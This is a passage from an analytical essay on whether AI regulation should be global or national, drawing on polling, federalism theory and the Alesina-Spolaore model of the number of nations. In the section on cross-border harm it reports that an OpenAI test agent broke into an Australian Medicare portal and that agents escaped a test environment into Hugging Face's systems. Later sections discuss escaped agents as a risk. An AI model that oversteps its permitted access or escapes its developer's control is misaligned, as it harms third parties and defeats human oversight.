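| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Think AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 30% (Australia) | 42% | 74% (Nigeria) |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Think AI needs regulation | 48% (India) | 70% | 86% (Finland) |

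In the Melbourne study, the share of people who worry about AI's risks varies by only 20 percentage points across countries, but the share who think the benefits outweigh the risks varies by 44. This looks like a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, and it is partly related to income. Half of the people in emerging economies think the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones.

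This disagreement may not last, though. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of respondents who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44% in Brazil and from 72% to 55% in India. Deep values don't usually change that quickly, so these answers probably reflect beliefs and recent experience as well.

People within a country can disagree more about AI than countries do. In Greece, 59% of adults aged 50 and over are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is wider than the 34-point gap between the most and least concerned countries in Pew's survey. In Germany, 43% of people who favour the right-wing populist AfD trust the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of people who do not favour the party. Separate national regimes can fit rules more closely to each country's preferences, but each regime would still apply the same rules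 to people who disagree within a country.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people make trade-offs when choosing between approaches to AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This allowed the researchers to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

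Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference appeared in all seven countries, though in China it was weak and could be due to chance. People who saw AI as risky favoured safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no difference. This fits the idea that much of the disagreement about safety is factual.

The choice between national and international rules mattered only about a quarter as much. People in five countries preferred international rules, the Chinese preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. China and the United States have the leading developers, which suggests that interests play a part. In the Melbourne study, at least 60% of people in every country, including China, supported international AI laws. The two results are compatible because its respondents could support both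 national and international regulation.

Support for international law in general is also weak evidence of support for any particular regime. In the Melbourne study, 83% of people knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of one, although the AI Act applies there.

The figures on trust cast some doubt on Oates's premise that local governments do what is best for their residents. Only 22% of Greeks trust their own country to regulate AI, but 38% trust the EU. In Nigeria, 46% trust their own country, while 79% trust the United States and 79% trust China. People who trust an outside regulator more than their own may not regard a rule from abroad as a loss. But the answers partly measure how much people like a government in general. In a US poll taken under a Republican president, 54% of Republicans trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with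 36% of Democrats.

Governments decide whether to join a common regime, and they often want something different from their publics. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American approach to be the furthest from what people in their survey want, including Americans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 41% of Americans expect federal AI regulation not to go far enough, while 27% expect it to go too far. Companies and security agencies also influence governments, and China's leaders don't face competitive elections. The polls suggest that voters in most democracies would tolerate a common safety regime, so if their governments refuse one, public opinion is probably not the reason.

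### Experiments, capture and one bad rule

Several regimes might be better even if every country had the same values, because nobody yet knows which rules work. Howell (2024) makes this case in *Competition in AI Regulation*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. She argues that governments and companies in a new industry have to try different arrangements to see which do best, and that early convergence on one global set of rules would be the worst outcome. She cites broadband, arguing that strict European rules led to less and later investment in fast fixed lines than lighter American rules did.

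The broadband example also shows how hard such comparisons are. Europe and the United States differ in much besides their broadband rules, including population density and the number of competing cable companies, so two cases can't isolate the effect of regulation. The problem is worse for rare disasters. If a strict regime cut the yearly chance of an AI disaster from 2% to 1%, there would still be a 74% chance that neither it nor a laxer regime had one in ten years, and their records would show no difference.

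Regulators could learn faster from near misses and test results, but only if they recorded the same things, which they don't at present. California and China, for example, ask for reports of very different incidents. Regulators would therefore learn more from experiments with different rules if the regimes shared a reporting system. A failed experiment can also hurt people who never agreed to it. If a country tries light rules and someone uses a model from there to attack a foreign bank, the bank's customers bear some of the harm.

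Competition doesn't automatically make regulators better either. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators licensed by a government. Each regulator chooses whether to spend money on good detection methods, and companies see its choice before deciding whether to take risks. If the government pays only for catching unsafe companies, regulators stop investing, because companies behave well under a good regulator, which then catches nobody and earns nothing. The scheme works much better if the government pays regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. The comparison with states is loose, since states are not private firms. But no government stands above states to pay for good regulation, and competition between them may reward something else, such as attracting developers.

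Another argument concerns capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. If a developer captures a single global regulator, no other regulator is left to check it. If there are instead three independent regimes, each with a 30% chance of capture, the chance that the industry captures all three is under 3%, but the chance that it captures at least one is 66%. More regimes are therefore safer if one honest regulator can protect everyone, for example by publishing test results that show a model is dangerous. But if one captured regulator can endanger everyone, for example by letting a developer release a dangerous model for download, more regimes increase the risk. Small regulators may also be easier to capture, since they have fewer experts and depend more on the companies for information.

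The last argument for having several regimes is that they insure against a bad global rule. If the whole world adopted a rule that blocked useful models or missed the main danger, no country would be left to show that another approach worked better. Howell feared in 2024 that the EU's AI Act would become such a rule. That has not happened so far, as China, South Korea and California all have their own rules.

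Separate regimes provide this insurance only where developers can follow different rules in different markets. If a large market sets a rule for training and developers build one model for everyone, a mistake in that rule spreads around the world without any treaty. A shared rule is also less risky when its members can correct it easily. The Digital Omnibus changed the EU's rules for all 27 members before the high-risk duties took effect. A treaty that needed every member's consent for an amendment would probably be much slower to fix.

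## Harm across borders and competition between regulators

The case for separate regimes rests largely on Oates's first premise, that what one place provides affects only the people who live there. For frontier AI this is often false. For example, on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that wasn't public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of its public models. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

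OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. The news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI had admitted in July that agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

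The damage in Australia was apparently minor, but Australia bore it while OpenAI benefited from the test. OpenAI also knew of the portal's flaw for four weeks before it warned anybody there. American regulators had little reason to prevent this. Under California's act, for example, reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's own emergency office, wherever in the world the damage occurs.

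### What a national regulator leaves out

A regulator that answers to its own voters will usually weigh the cost of a stricter rule against the harm it prevents at home. On the same 0-to-10 scale of strictness, suppose that each extra point prevents $12 million of harm a year at home and $30 million abroad. The first point costs the country $5 million a year, the second $10 million, the third $15 million and so on. The national regulator stops at 2, because the third point would cost more than it saves at home. If the regulator counted everybody's harm, each point would be worth $42 million and it would go up to 8. By stopping at 2 instead of 8, the country saves itself a net $93 million a year but leaves the rest of the world $180 million worse off.

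The same reasoning works without the numbers. Let C(s) be the cost of a rule of strictness s, H(s) the harm it prevents at home and F(s) the harm it prevents abroad. The national regulator chooses the s at which a little more strictness would add as much cost as it prevents harm at home, so C′(s) = H′(s). The best rule for the world also counts harm abroad, so it has C′(s) = H′(s) + F′(s). If each further step in strictness adds more cost than the last and stricter rules also protect foreigners, the national rule is laxer than the best rule for the world.

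Separate regimes can be too lax in some countries and too strict in others at the same time. The incentive to be lax is clearest in countries where developers are based, such as the United States, since they receive most of the profits and so bear most of the cost of strict rules. A country that only buys the models, such as Australia, may be too strict. If its regulator demands an expensive change to a useful model, part of the cost falls on foreign shareholders and on customers elsewhere, and the regulator may ignore both.

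A country can also make foreign developers take its losses into account by holding them liable, which Australia has begun to consider. The government asked a task force whether OpenAI had broken the law, but the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Australia will create a regulator and make AI companies report hacks. The reporting requirement is less certain than this suggests, because the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The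 review also asked for options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents.

Liability deters a developer only if the victim finds out. If Australia discovers one breach in ten, the fine has to be ten times the harm to deter as much as a fine equal to the harm that the company was sure to pay. Heavy fines also give companies a reason not to report breaches, which is probably why Australia expects to give some protection to those that report promptly. No fine can cover a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Liability may well be enough for incidents like the Medicare breach, but it is a poor substitute for shared rules on the largest risks.

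### The sum, the weakest effort and the best effort

How much one lax country matters to the others depends on how national efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three possibilities in 1983.

In some cases, the outcome depends on countries' total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a one-tonne cut helps everyone just as much whichever country makes it. One lax country does limited harm, and the others can make up for it by doing more. But each country does too little, and has even less reason to act when others do a lot.

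In other cases the weakest effort decides the result. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island on which each resident builds the stretch of dyke on their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so building higher than that is pointless. Residents who would mind a flood as much as their neighbours gain nothing by skimping. But a resident who can't afford a dyke, or doesn't believe in floods, leaves everybody exposed.

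Finally, sometimes only the best effort counts. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, one successful mission to deflect it is enough, and a second, less capable mission adds nothing. Each country may then wait for another to pay.

Theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, looks like a weakest-effort problem. A thief with a copy can run the model anywhere and remove its safeguards. Suppose four countries each have a developer with an equally capable model. Three of them hold the yearly chance of theft to 1%, and the fourth leaves it at 20%. The chance that somebody steals at least one model in a year is then 22%. Cutting the risk to 0.1% in each of the three careful countries would lower that total only to 20%, while cutting it to 1% in the fourth would lower it to 4%.

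This assignment depends on the four models being equally capable. If one developer is a year ahead, thieves will want its model most, so security in that developer's country matters far more than security in the others. The leading country can also refuse to let developers keep copies in places with poor security, which removes the weakest point without having to persuade anyone else to improve their security.

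The open release of a dangerous model is similar. If one country lets a developer publish the weights, people everywhere can download them, and strict rules elsewhere can't recall the file. Only countries with a developer near the frontier matter here, so the weakest effort is that of one country among perhaps half a dozen rather than two hundred. People disagree more about whether open release is a failure. It lets researchers and poorer countries use and inspect a model without anyone's permission. If openly released models trail the best closed ones by a year, governments also have some time to fix the weaknesses that such models could exploit. Anyone who expects a year to be enough will see each country's own defences as the main protection, and these mostly protect that country.

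A new safety technique comes closest to the best-effort case. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions and publishes it, every developer can use it, even if forty other laboratories failed to find one. Methods of regulation can spread in the same way. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments license competing private regulators, argues that smaller and poorer countries would benefit from methods that regulators develop to win licences in larger ones.

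But a technique only helps if developers use it. If it makes a model slower or more expensive to run, some developers won't adopt it unless somebody forces them to. Safety then depends on the developers' total effort, or on the weakest effort if one developer can do enough damage without the technique.

The same uncertainty affects agents that escape their developer's control. If most incidents resemble the Medicare breach, their damage adds up across developers, so a country that halves its own incidents helps everyone even if others do nothing. If a single escaped agent could cause a global catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. People who disagree about how much harm an escaped agent could do will therefore also disagree about how dangerous it is to leave one country out of a common regime.

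### When developers can move

Governments may also relax their rules deliberately to attract developers or to keep them. Lawyers call it regulatory arbitrage when a company exploits differences between countries' rules, for instance by moving its work to the country with the laxest rules. If countries keep undercutting each other's rules to benefit from this, the result is a race to the bottom.

Suppose two countries each host one developer, which brings in $100 million a year in taxes and wages. Under lax rules, each developer would cause $40 million of harm a year in each country. Strict rules prevent the harm. The possible results are:

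| | Country A gains | Country B gains |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | $100 million | $100 million |
| A lax, B strict, and B's developer moves to A | $120 million | −$80 million |
| Both lax | $20 million | $20 million |

Countries A and B each do better by relaxing their rules, whatever the other does, so both relax them and end up $80 million a year worse off than if both had stayed strict. This happens only because the developers move. If the developers stayed where they were, a country that relaxed its rules would gain $60 million instead of $100 million, and neither country would relax them.

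A developer can't avoid every rule by moving. A French company that moves to Texas still has to comply with the AI Act if it wants French customers. But moving can help a developer avoid rules on its internal work, such as how it trains models, guards their weights or tests them before release. The Medicare breach came from an internal test, so rules that apply only to products on a country's market would not have covered it.

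There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of a leading developer moving its headquarters or its training because of AI rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed in California since its AI act took effect in January 2026. This is weak evidence that rules don't drive developers away, because meeting California's duties costs little compared with moving thousands of specialists. A tougher law could lead some to move. Most leading Western developers were also based in the United States already, where the rules are fairly light, so few had a stricter country to leave.

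Developers can also stay and change the rules. Lancieri and colleagues think that Mistral, a French developer, partly did this in the EU. They also argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, blocking enforcement of European data-protection law. A threat to move or to withhold a product can be enough to change the rules, and a government can't easily tell whether the company means it.

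In 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk duties and Colorado replaced its AI Act with a lighter law. Competition for developers may have contributed to both decisions, but so may lobbying, lawsuits and doubts about whether the rules would work. Australia moved towards stricter rules after the Medicare breach, even though Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington had already criticised Australia's rules for technology companies. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. A country with no frontier developers has none to lose, so it has less reason to join a race to the bottom.

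### When one market's rules spread

A large market's strict rules can also spread abroad without an agreement. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" because the EU has produced many examples. Apple, for instance, switched its phones to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it.

A developer facing a strict European rule can follow it everywhere, make a separate version for Europe or leave the European market. It will probably choose whichever costs least. Suppose it earns $500 million a year in profit from Europe, and a separate version would cost $300 million a year. If following the rule worldwide costs $100 million, the developer does that, and users in Brazil also get the European safeguard. If following it worldwide costs $400 million, perhaps because customers elsewhere dislike the change, the developer makes the separate version. It would leave Europe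 only if each of these options cost more than $500 million.

The effect should therefore be strongest for rules on training, because training a second version of a model is expensive. If the EU chooses a good safety test, other countries are protected without any effort of their own, but they would also be affected by the EU's mistakes.

There is little evidence on how AI companies respond to stricter rules in one market. Meta's delayed European launches suggest that staying out at least temporarily is sometimes cheaper than complying. But when a company applies a European safeguard to all its customers without announcing it, the press doesn't report it, so the public record probably makes withdrawal look more common than it is.

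### Four possible outcomes

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model these forces together as a game between governments and companies. Within a country, the government moves first by deciding whether to regulate. If companies evade its rules, the regulator either steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. The companies' last move is to leave the market. A regulator that expects to fail at a later step may not regulate at all. For example, a small country has little reason to pass a rule if it knows that it can't enforce the rule against a foreign developer, or that the developer would rather leave than comply.

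When many countries play this game at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results:

- **Multiple local regimes.** Countries keep their own rules and put up with some evasion, while companies still operate across borders.
- **Harmonisation.** Differences become expensive enough that governments align their rules or recognise each other's decisions. Competition authorities did this for mergers, because one country could block a deal that all the others had approved.
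- **Unilateral imposition.** One large market sets the standard for everybody, as in the Brussels effect.
- **Global fragmentation.** Countries insist on full control whatever it costs, and companies build separate products or abandon markets.

*AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) explains that states are largely choosing between two risks. Separate rules invite arbitrage if companies can operate freely across borders, but closing the gaps through national measures leads to fragmentation. Countries with similar interests can avoid some of both risks by harmonising their rules with one another, but Lancieri and his colleagues expect strong pressure towards isolation because the stakes in AI are so high.

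Around the middle of 2025, they predicted "strategic fragmentation", in which countries would insist on independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, but cooperate where it benefited them. They thought a global regime or a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. Events up to December 2026 fit this prediction fairly well. The EU, California, China and South Korea have binding rules that differ considerably, while a group of government institutes tests models together without the United States. They worried most that companies would bring about harmonisation by persuading every government to leave them alone. That looks less likely after the incidents of 2026, though the voluntary American Accord shows that governments and developers can still agree on very light rules.

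The account sorts possibilities into four outcomes but doesn't estimate how much welfare each would produce. A study of another industry gives some idea of how a welfare comparison might turn out.

### A worked example from aviation

*Competing firms, competing regulators* (Adler, Andreana and de Jong, 2026) models charges on airlines' carbon emissions in North America and Western Europe. Regulators first set a charge per tonne, and airlines then choose their fares, flight frequency and aircraft. Each regional regulator cares about its own passengers, airlines, tax revenue and share of the climate damage. A global regulator counts all of these for both regions.

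The model uses 24 airports, half in each region, with routes inside each region and across the Atlantic, and the authors calibrated it to conditions in 2019. They put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at €200 and tripled it to include aviation's other effects on the climate. Both regions benefit equally from any cut in emissions. Compared with no charge at all, welfare changes as follows:

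| Who sets the charge | Charge per tonne | Europe, € billion a year | North America, € billion a year | Total, € billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regional regulators | €51 in Europe, €29 in North America | +8.1 | +3.1 | +11.2 |
| One global regulator, uniform charge | €60 | +18.0 | −4.3 | +13.7 |
| One global regulator, different charges | €51 in Europe, €60 in North America | +18.8 | −4.8 | +14.0 |
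| Global and regional regulators together | €53 global, plus a €10 subsidy in North America | +16.1 | −2.9 | +13.2 |

A global regulator that can set a different charge for each region does best, but most of the improvement over regional regulation comes from coordination. Moving from two regulators to a uniform global charge adds €2.5 billion a year, and letting the charge differ by region adds only another €0.2 billion. The advantage of a uniform charge over two regulators depends on how different the regions are. In a simpler version of the model, Adler and colleagues lengthened the flights in one region, and beyond some point a uniform global charge did worse than two separate regulators.

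North America loses under the best scheme because its charge roughly doubles, from €29 to €60, while Europe's stays the same. Compared with regional regulation, its airlines lose an extra €8.8 billion a year and its passengers €8.0 billion. It gains €6.1 billion from reduced climate damage and €2.9 billion in revenue, leaving it €7.8 billion worse off. Europe gets the same reduction in damage. It also receives half of the pooled revenue, although North American flights cause about two-thirds of the damage when there is no charge. Europe would have to pay North America between €7.8 billion and €10.6 billion a year for both to prefer the global scheme to separate regulation.

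A different region loses from joining if the harm is smaller. With climate damage at 30% of the original figure, the best global scheme subsidises airlines, because the model's airlines have market power and would otherwise fly too little. Europe then loses from joining, and North America would have to compensate it. Since estimates of the harm from frontier AI differ by far more than this, governments could easily disagree about who should compensate whom.

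The model also supports the earlier point that separate regulators can be too strict. In its simplest version, both regions charge for the same route and each ignores the losses of the other's passengers and airline, so together they charge too much. In the full version, most flights stay within one region, so each regulator's own people bear most of the cost of its charge but get only half of the climate benefit. This gives each regulator a reason to charge less. North America's charge is less than half of what it would be under the best global scheme, though Europe's is the same as it would be under that scheme.

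The United States resembles North America in the model because it has the larger industry and would bear much of the cost of a strict common rule. But the model's numbers shouldn't be applied to AI. The harm from emissions depends on their total, so a charge in one region helps even if the other has none, whereas strict security in one country may achieve almost nothing if thieves can take an equally good AI model from another. The airlines in the model also can't add new airports in response to a charge, while a developer can copy an AI model to another country in hours. Finally, the model has only two regions, so it leaves out what China would do.

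Compensation would also be harder to arrange for AI. An emissions charge raises about €30 billion a year under the best scheme, and Europe could pay North America out of its half of the revenue. Rules on testing and security raise almost no money, so any payment to the United States would have to come from other countries' budgets.

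## The efficient number of regimes and the number that free choice produces

Savings on oversight and harm across borders are reasons to have few regimes, while differences in values are a reason to have many. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) weighs such savings against such differences. Its model compares the best number of countries with the number that would form if people could choose their borders. Applying it to AI regimes is only an analogy. For instance, a person normally lives in one country, while a developer may answer to four regimes at once. But the trade-off is the same, and the model shows why free choice can produce the wrong number even when everyone chooses sensibly.

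### People on a line

In the model, the world's people live evenly spread along a line of length 1. A person's position is the kind of government that person wants, so neighbours want similar things. The line is cut into N countries, each with one government. A government costs k however many people it serves, and its citizens share the bill equally. People whose government is exactly what they want get its full value, and everyone else loses ga for each unit of distance between the government they have and the one they want. (In the original, g is the value of a government and a is how fast that value falls with distance. Only the product matters here.)

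When the model is applied to AI, states take the place of people and regimes take the place of countries. A state's position on the line is then the rule it would like best, k is the yearly cost of one more regime, and ga measures the preference cost. This cost grows in proportion to distance, not with the square of distance as in the earlier two-country example.

The cheapest way to cut the line into N pieces is to make them equal and put each government in the middle of its piece. Each piece is 1/N long, so the people at its edges are 1/(2N) from their government, and the average person is half as far away, at 1/(4N). Adding the cost of the governments to the loss from distance gives the total cost:

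Nk + ga/(4N)

One more country adds k to the first term and takes roughly ga/(4N²) off the second. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, so the efficient number is

N = √(ga/4k)

If ga = 100 and k = 1, the efficient number is 5. The five regimes cost 5 to run, and the states lose another 5 because the rules don't quite suit them, for a total of 10. The total would be 26 with one regime and 12.5 with ten, so with these numbers having far too few regimes is much worse than having far too many. The units are arbitrary, and a result of 5 doesn't show whether the four binding regimes that exist today are too few.

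IFP estimates that a full testing centre costs $84 million a year. If that were all of k, the cost of an extra regime, one regime for the world would beat two only if a single global rule imposed a preference cost of less than $168 million a year on all countries together, or about two cents per person. A cost that low seems very unlikely. The threshold would be far higher if k included the cost of training a second model for the second regime. Without that cost, savings on oversight can justify sharing a regime among similar countries, but probably not a single regime for everyone.

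### Why votes produce too many

Now suppose that nobody plans the borders. People may create or abolish a country if a majority in every affected country agrees. Each person votes in their own interest, and nobody compensates the losers.

The problem is easiest to see when one country splits into two. This example uses ga = 6 and k = 1. Before the split, the only government is at the midpoint, 0.5. Afterwards there are two, at 0.25 and 0.75, and each person's share of the cost rises by 1. Everyone in the outer quarters of the line is now 0.25 closer to their government, which is worth 1.5 to them, so they gain 0.5 after the extra cost. A person at exactly 0.5 used to have the ideal government and is now 0.25 away from the nearest one, so they lose 1.5 plus the extra cost, a total of 2.5. About 58% of people gain from the split, so a majority votes for it. But the losers lose more in total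 than the winners gain, so the total cost rises from 2.5 to 2.75.

The same thing happens at any number of countries. Alesina and Spolaore (1996), in *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*, show that going from N countries to N + 1 brings the median voter closer to their government by 1/(2N(N + 1)). The average person gets closer by only half as much. Majorities therefore keep approving new countries after the average person has stopped gaining from them. They stop at the whole number for which

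N(N − 1) ≤ ga/2k ≤ N(N + 1)

or roughly

N = √(ga/2k)

With ga = 100 and k = 1, ga/2k is 50. That lies between 7 × 6 = 42 and 7 × 8 = 56, so free choice produces 7 regimes at a total cost of 10.57.

The waste from free choice is small. If the number of regimes need not be whole, free choice produces √2 times the efficient number, whatever ga and k are. This raises the cost of running the regimes by 41% and cuts the preference cost by 29%. The two costs are equal at the efficient number, so the total rises by half the difference between these percentages, about 6%. Requiring a whole number of regimes can increase the waste, as in the split above, where it was 10%.

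Joining a treaty differs considerably from a referendum on borders, however, because a state can usually leave a treaty without a vote by the other members. Alesina and Spolaore also tested a rule closer to treaty withdrawal, under which any group of neighbours may break away and pay for its own government if they all gain. In one of their simulations, worlds of two to five countries broke up, but worlds of six or more stayed intact.

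Under this rule, in the example with ga = 100 and k = 1, three regimes are enough to stop any group from breaking away. Eight would be too many to last, because if one became slightly larger than its neighbour, its cost per head would fall and states at the border would keep switching to it. Anything from three to seven regimes can therefore persist, including the efficient five. Which number the world ends up with depends on where it starts. States that start with seven regimes would have no reason to move to five unless somebody organised the mergers.

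In both versions of the model, everybody belongs to some country and pays for it. In practice, a state can also free-ride by declining to join any AI regime and relying on others for its safety, and free-riding has different remedies.

### Adding harm across borders

The basic model also has no spillovers, meaning that people care only about their own government. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, list among the advantages of large countries that they can deal with harm that one region causes another. They give the example of European fishing, where separate national policies would lead to overfishing. They also suggest that policies against global warming might justify centralisation at the world level.

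A simple extension shows how much spillovers could matter. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from Alesina and Spolaore. With N equal regimes, a share 1 − 1/N of the world lives outside any one of them. If harm spreads evenly, the same share of the harm that a regime allows falls on outsiders, and its regulator ignores it. Let e be the loss the world would suffer if the regimes were so small that nearly all harm fell on outsiders. The total cost becomes

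Nk + ga/(4N) + e(1 − 1/N)

and the efficient number is now √((ga/4 − e)/k), as long as this is at least 1. If it isn't, a single regime is best.

The effect on free choice depends on whether voters notice the harm. If they ignore it when they vote, they still choose seven regimes. If they understand that every new regime exposes them to more harm from abroad, they choose fewer. Alesina and Spolaore studied a similar case in which countries spend money on defence against each other. The defence bill per head grows with the number of countries in the same way, as 1 − 1/N, and voters take it into account because they pay it. They therefore vote for fewer countries when conflict is more likely. The results for ga = 100 and k = 1 are:

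| e | Efficient number | Total cost | Number if voters ignore the harm | Total cost | Number if voters count the harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 10.57 | 7 | 10.57 |
| 16 | 3 | 22 | 7 | 24.29 | 6 | 23.50 |
| 24 | 1 | 26 | 7 | 31.14 | 5 | 29.20 |

Raising e by half, from 16 to 24, reduces the efficient number of regimes from three to one. The extra cost of free choice also rises, and at e = 24 the seven regimes it produces cost about 20% more than the single regime would. Even well-informed voters would agree to a single regime only once e reached 48, about twice the level at which it becomes efficient. As before, they undervalue sharing because the median voter gains more from a new regime than the average person does.

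Nobody has measured e for frontier AI. People could put it close to zero or far above 24, depending on how much damage they expect from escaped agents. Two people could therefore agree about what oversight costs and how much national values differ, and still disagree about whether the world needs five regimes or one.

The spillover term also assumes that harm adds up across regimes. If everyone's safety depended only on the weakest regime, two regimes could be as dangerous as seven, and the loss might be the full e for any number above one. The efficient number would then stay at five until e passed 16 and drop directly to one, because merging five regimes into three would not improve safety.

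### Uneven populations

Alesina and Spolaore's finding that free choice gives too many countries depends heavily on the assumption that people are evenly spread. Radax (2009), in *The Number and Size of Nations Revisited*, replaced the even spread with a flexible family of curves that can pile people up in the middle, at one end or at both ends. The equations no longer have a neat solution, so he searched for the best and the stable arrangements by computer, for up to about five countries. He found four kinds of result as g, the value of a government, increases:

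| How people are spread | Free choice compared with the efficient number |
|---|---|
| Almost evenly | Always too many countries, as in the original model |
| In a low, broad hump | Too many or too few, and the answer switches once as g rises |
| In a more pronounced hump | Too many only in a middle range of g, and too few outside it |
| Crowded towards one end | Too few countries |

The fourth result was the most common across the populations Radax tried, and the original result held only for those very close to an even spread. These frequencies depend on which curves he chose to test, so they don't estimate how likely each error is in the real world. His results do show that "free choice gives too many" is not a general rule.

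One of his examples shows how free choice can produce too few countries. Most people live near the right-hand end of the line, and the best arrangement has three countries. The one on the right covers less than a fifth of the line but contains nearly half the people, so each of them pays little for its government. People just across its border prefer it to the middle country because it is cheaper and its government is closer to what they want. Each newcomer lowers the cost per head, which attracts the next one. Eventually only two countries are left, and the one on the right has two-thirds of the people. If the population were spread evenly and the costs were the same, the formulas would give an efficient number of about 3 and a free-choice number of about 4.5.

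Something similar could happen with AI regimes. If many countries want roughly the same rules, they can split the cost of a common regime and afford a good testing team. A country with somewhat different views may join because it can't match that on its own. Joining makes sense for that country but leaves the remaining countries with fewer partners for a regime that would suit them better. The efficient middle regime then never forms, even though no country was forced to join the large one.

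Two other studies changed the model in different ways and also found that there can be too many countries or too few. In *Equilibrium National Border and Its Stability*, Berg and Kim (2016) let a larger country provide more public goods instead of the same ones at a lower price. They considered at most two countries, which merge only if everyone agrees. A merger doubles the distance to the government for people at the far ends of the line, who lose twice as much as the average person. If the gain from merging is larger than the average loss but smaller than the loss at the ends, two countries stay separate when one would be better. But if people differ enough, one country can be too few.

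Berg and Kim also found that a border is less stable when the populations on either side are similar. If people on both sides want nearly the same thing, the first few to switch countries make the one they join more attractive, and their neighbours follow. By this logic, two AI regimes with nearly identical rules are more likely to merge than two with very different ones, and they would lose less by merging.

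In *Globalization and Political Geography*, Etro (2003) also lets voters choose how much their government spends. Countries then tend to be too small when the government mostly supplies things people could buy for themselves, such as schoolbooks, and can be too large when it supplies things that are hard to replace, such as defence. AI oversight includes some of both. A bank can pay for a private test of the model it uses, but it can't buy protection from a model that someone else releases. If the second kind of protection matters more, Etro's result is some reason to worry that regimes will be too large.

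There is little evidence on which error is more common in practice. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) cites a study of Japanese municipalities by Hayashi, Nishikawa and Weese, who found large economies of scale and too many municipalities. This supports the original result, but municipalities in one country differ far less in their values than states do, and they are subject to a national government.

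### When two states host most of the developers

The United States and China host most of the leading developers, so the even spread describes frontier AI particularly poorly. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that both countries have large research and commercial sectors but organise regulatory authority differently. The countries with the developers may not be the ones whose publics care most about safety. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey experiment, the preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain and Germany and weakest in China and India.

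Radax notes that his work leaves out realistic populations with several peaks. His closest case is a population concentrated at both ends of the line, where he finds some cases of the third kind, in which free choice may produce too many countries or too few. But the simplest case of two blocs can be worked out by hand.

Suppose that half the world's people live in each of two blocs, that the blocs' ideal rules are 0.15 apart on the line, and that ga = 100, k = 1 and e = 16, as before. If the blocs merge their regimes, everyone saves 1 on oversight and avoids 8 of harm from the other bloc, but loses 7.5 from living under a rule halfway between the two ideals. Each person therefore gains 1.5 overall, so both blocs should be willing to merge.

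In Alesina and Spolaore's model, however, a majority sets the policy after the borders are fixed. If one bloc has slightly more people, it will choose its own ideal rule. Each person in both blocs then gains 9 from lower costs and less harm, but those in the smaller bloc also lose 15 because the rule is so far from what they want, which leaves them 6 worse off. They can foresee this and stay out, so the merger fails even though it would have been efficient and a rule that suits both blocs exists.

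This suggests that the United States and China would have to agree on the rule, and on how to change it, before either joined. That is easier for two states than for a continent of voters, because they can negotiate directly. But either could later press for changes, and each would need some assurance that the other couldn't impose its own rule.

Two dominant hosts also make the number of regimes a less useful measure, because spillovers probably depend more on which states share a regime. The spillover term treats every country as an equal source of harm. If most harm comes from models developed in two countries, merging the regimes of ten countries without developers would save money but prevent very little harm. Five regimes, with the two hosts sharing one, could be safer than three regimes if each host had its own and ignored the harm it caused abroad.

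### Whether compensation restores efficiency

Free choice produces too many countries in the model because everyone pays the same share of the costs, while a common policy suits some people much better than others. In the working-paper version of *On the Number and Size of Nations*, Alesina and Spolaore therefore limit this claim to cases "without an appropriate redistributive scheme". An efficient union could survive if those who gain most from a common policy paid those who gain least.

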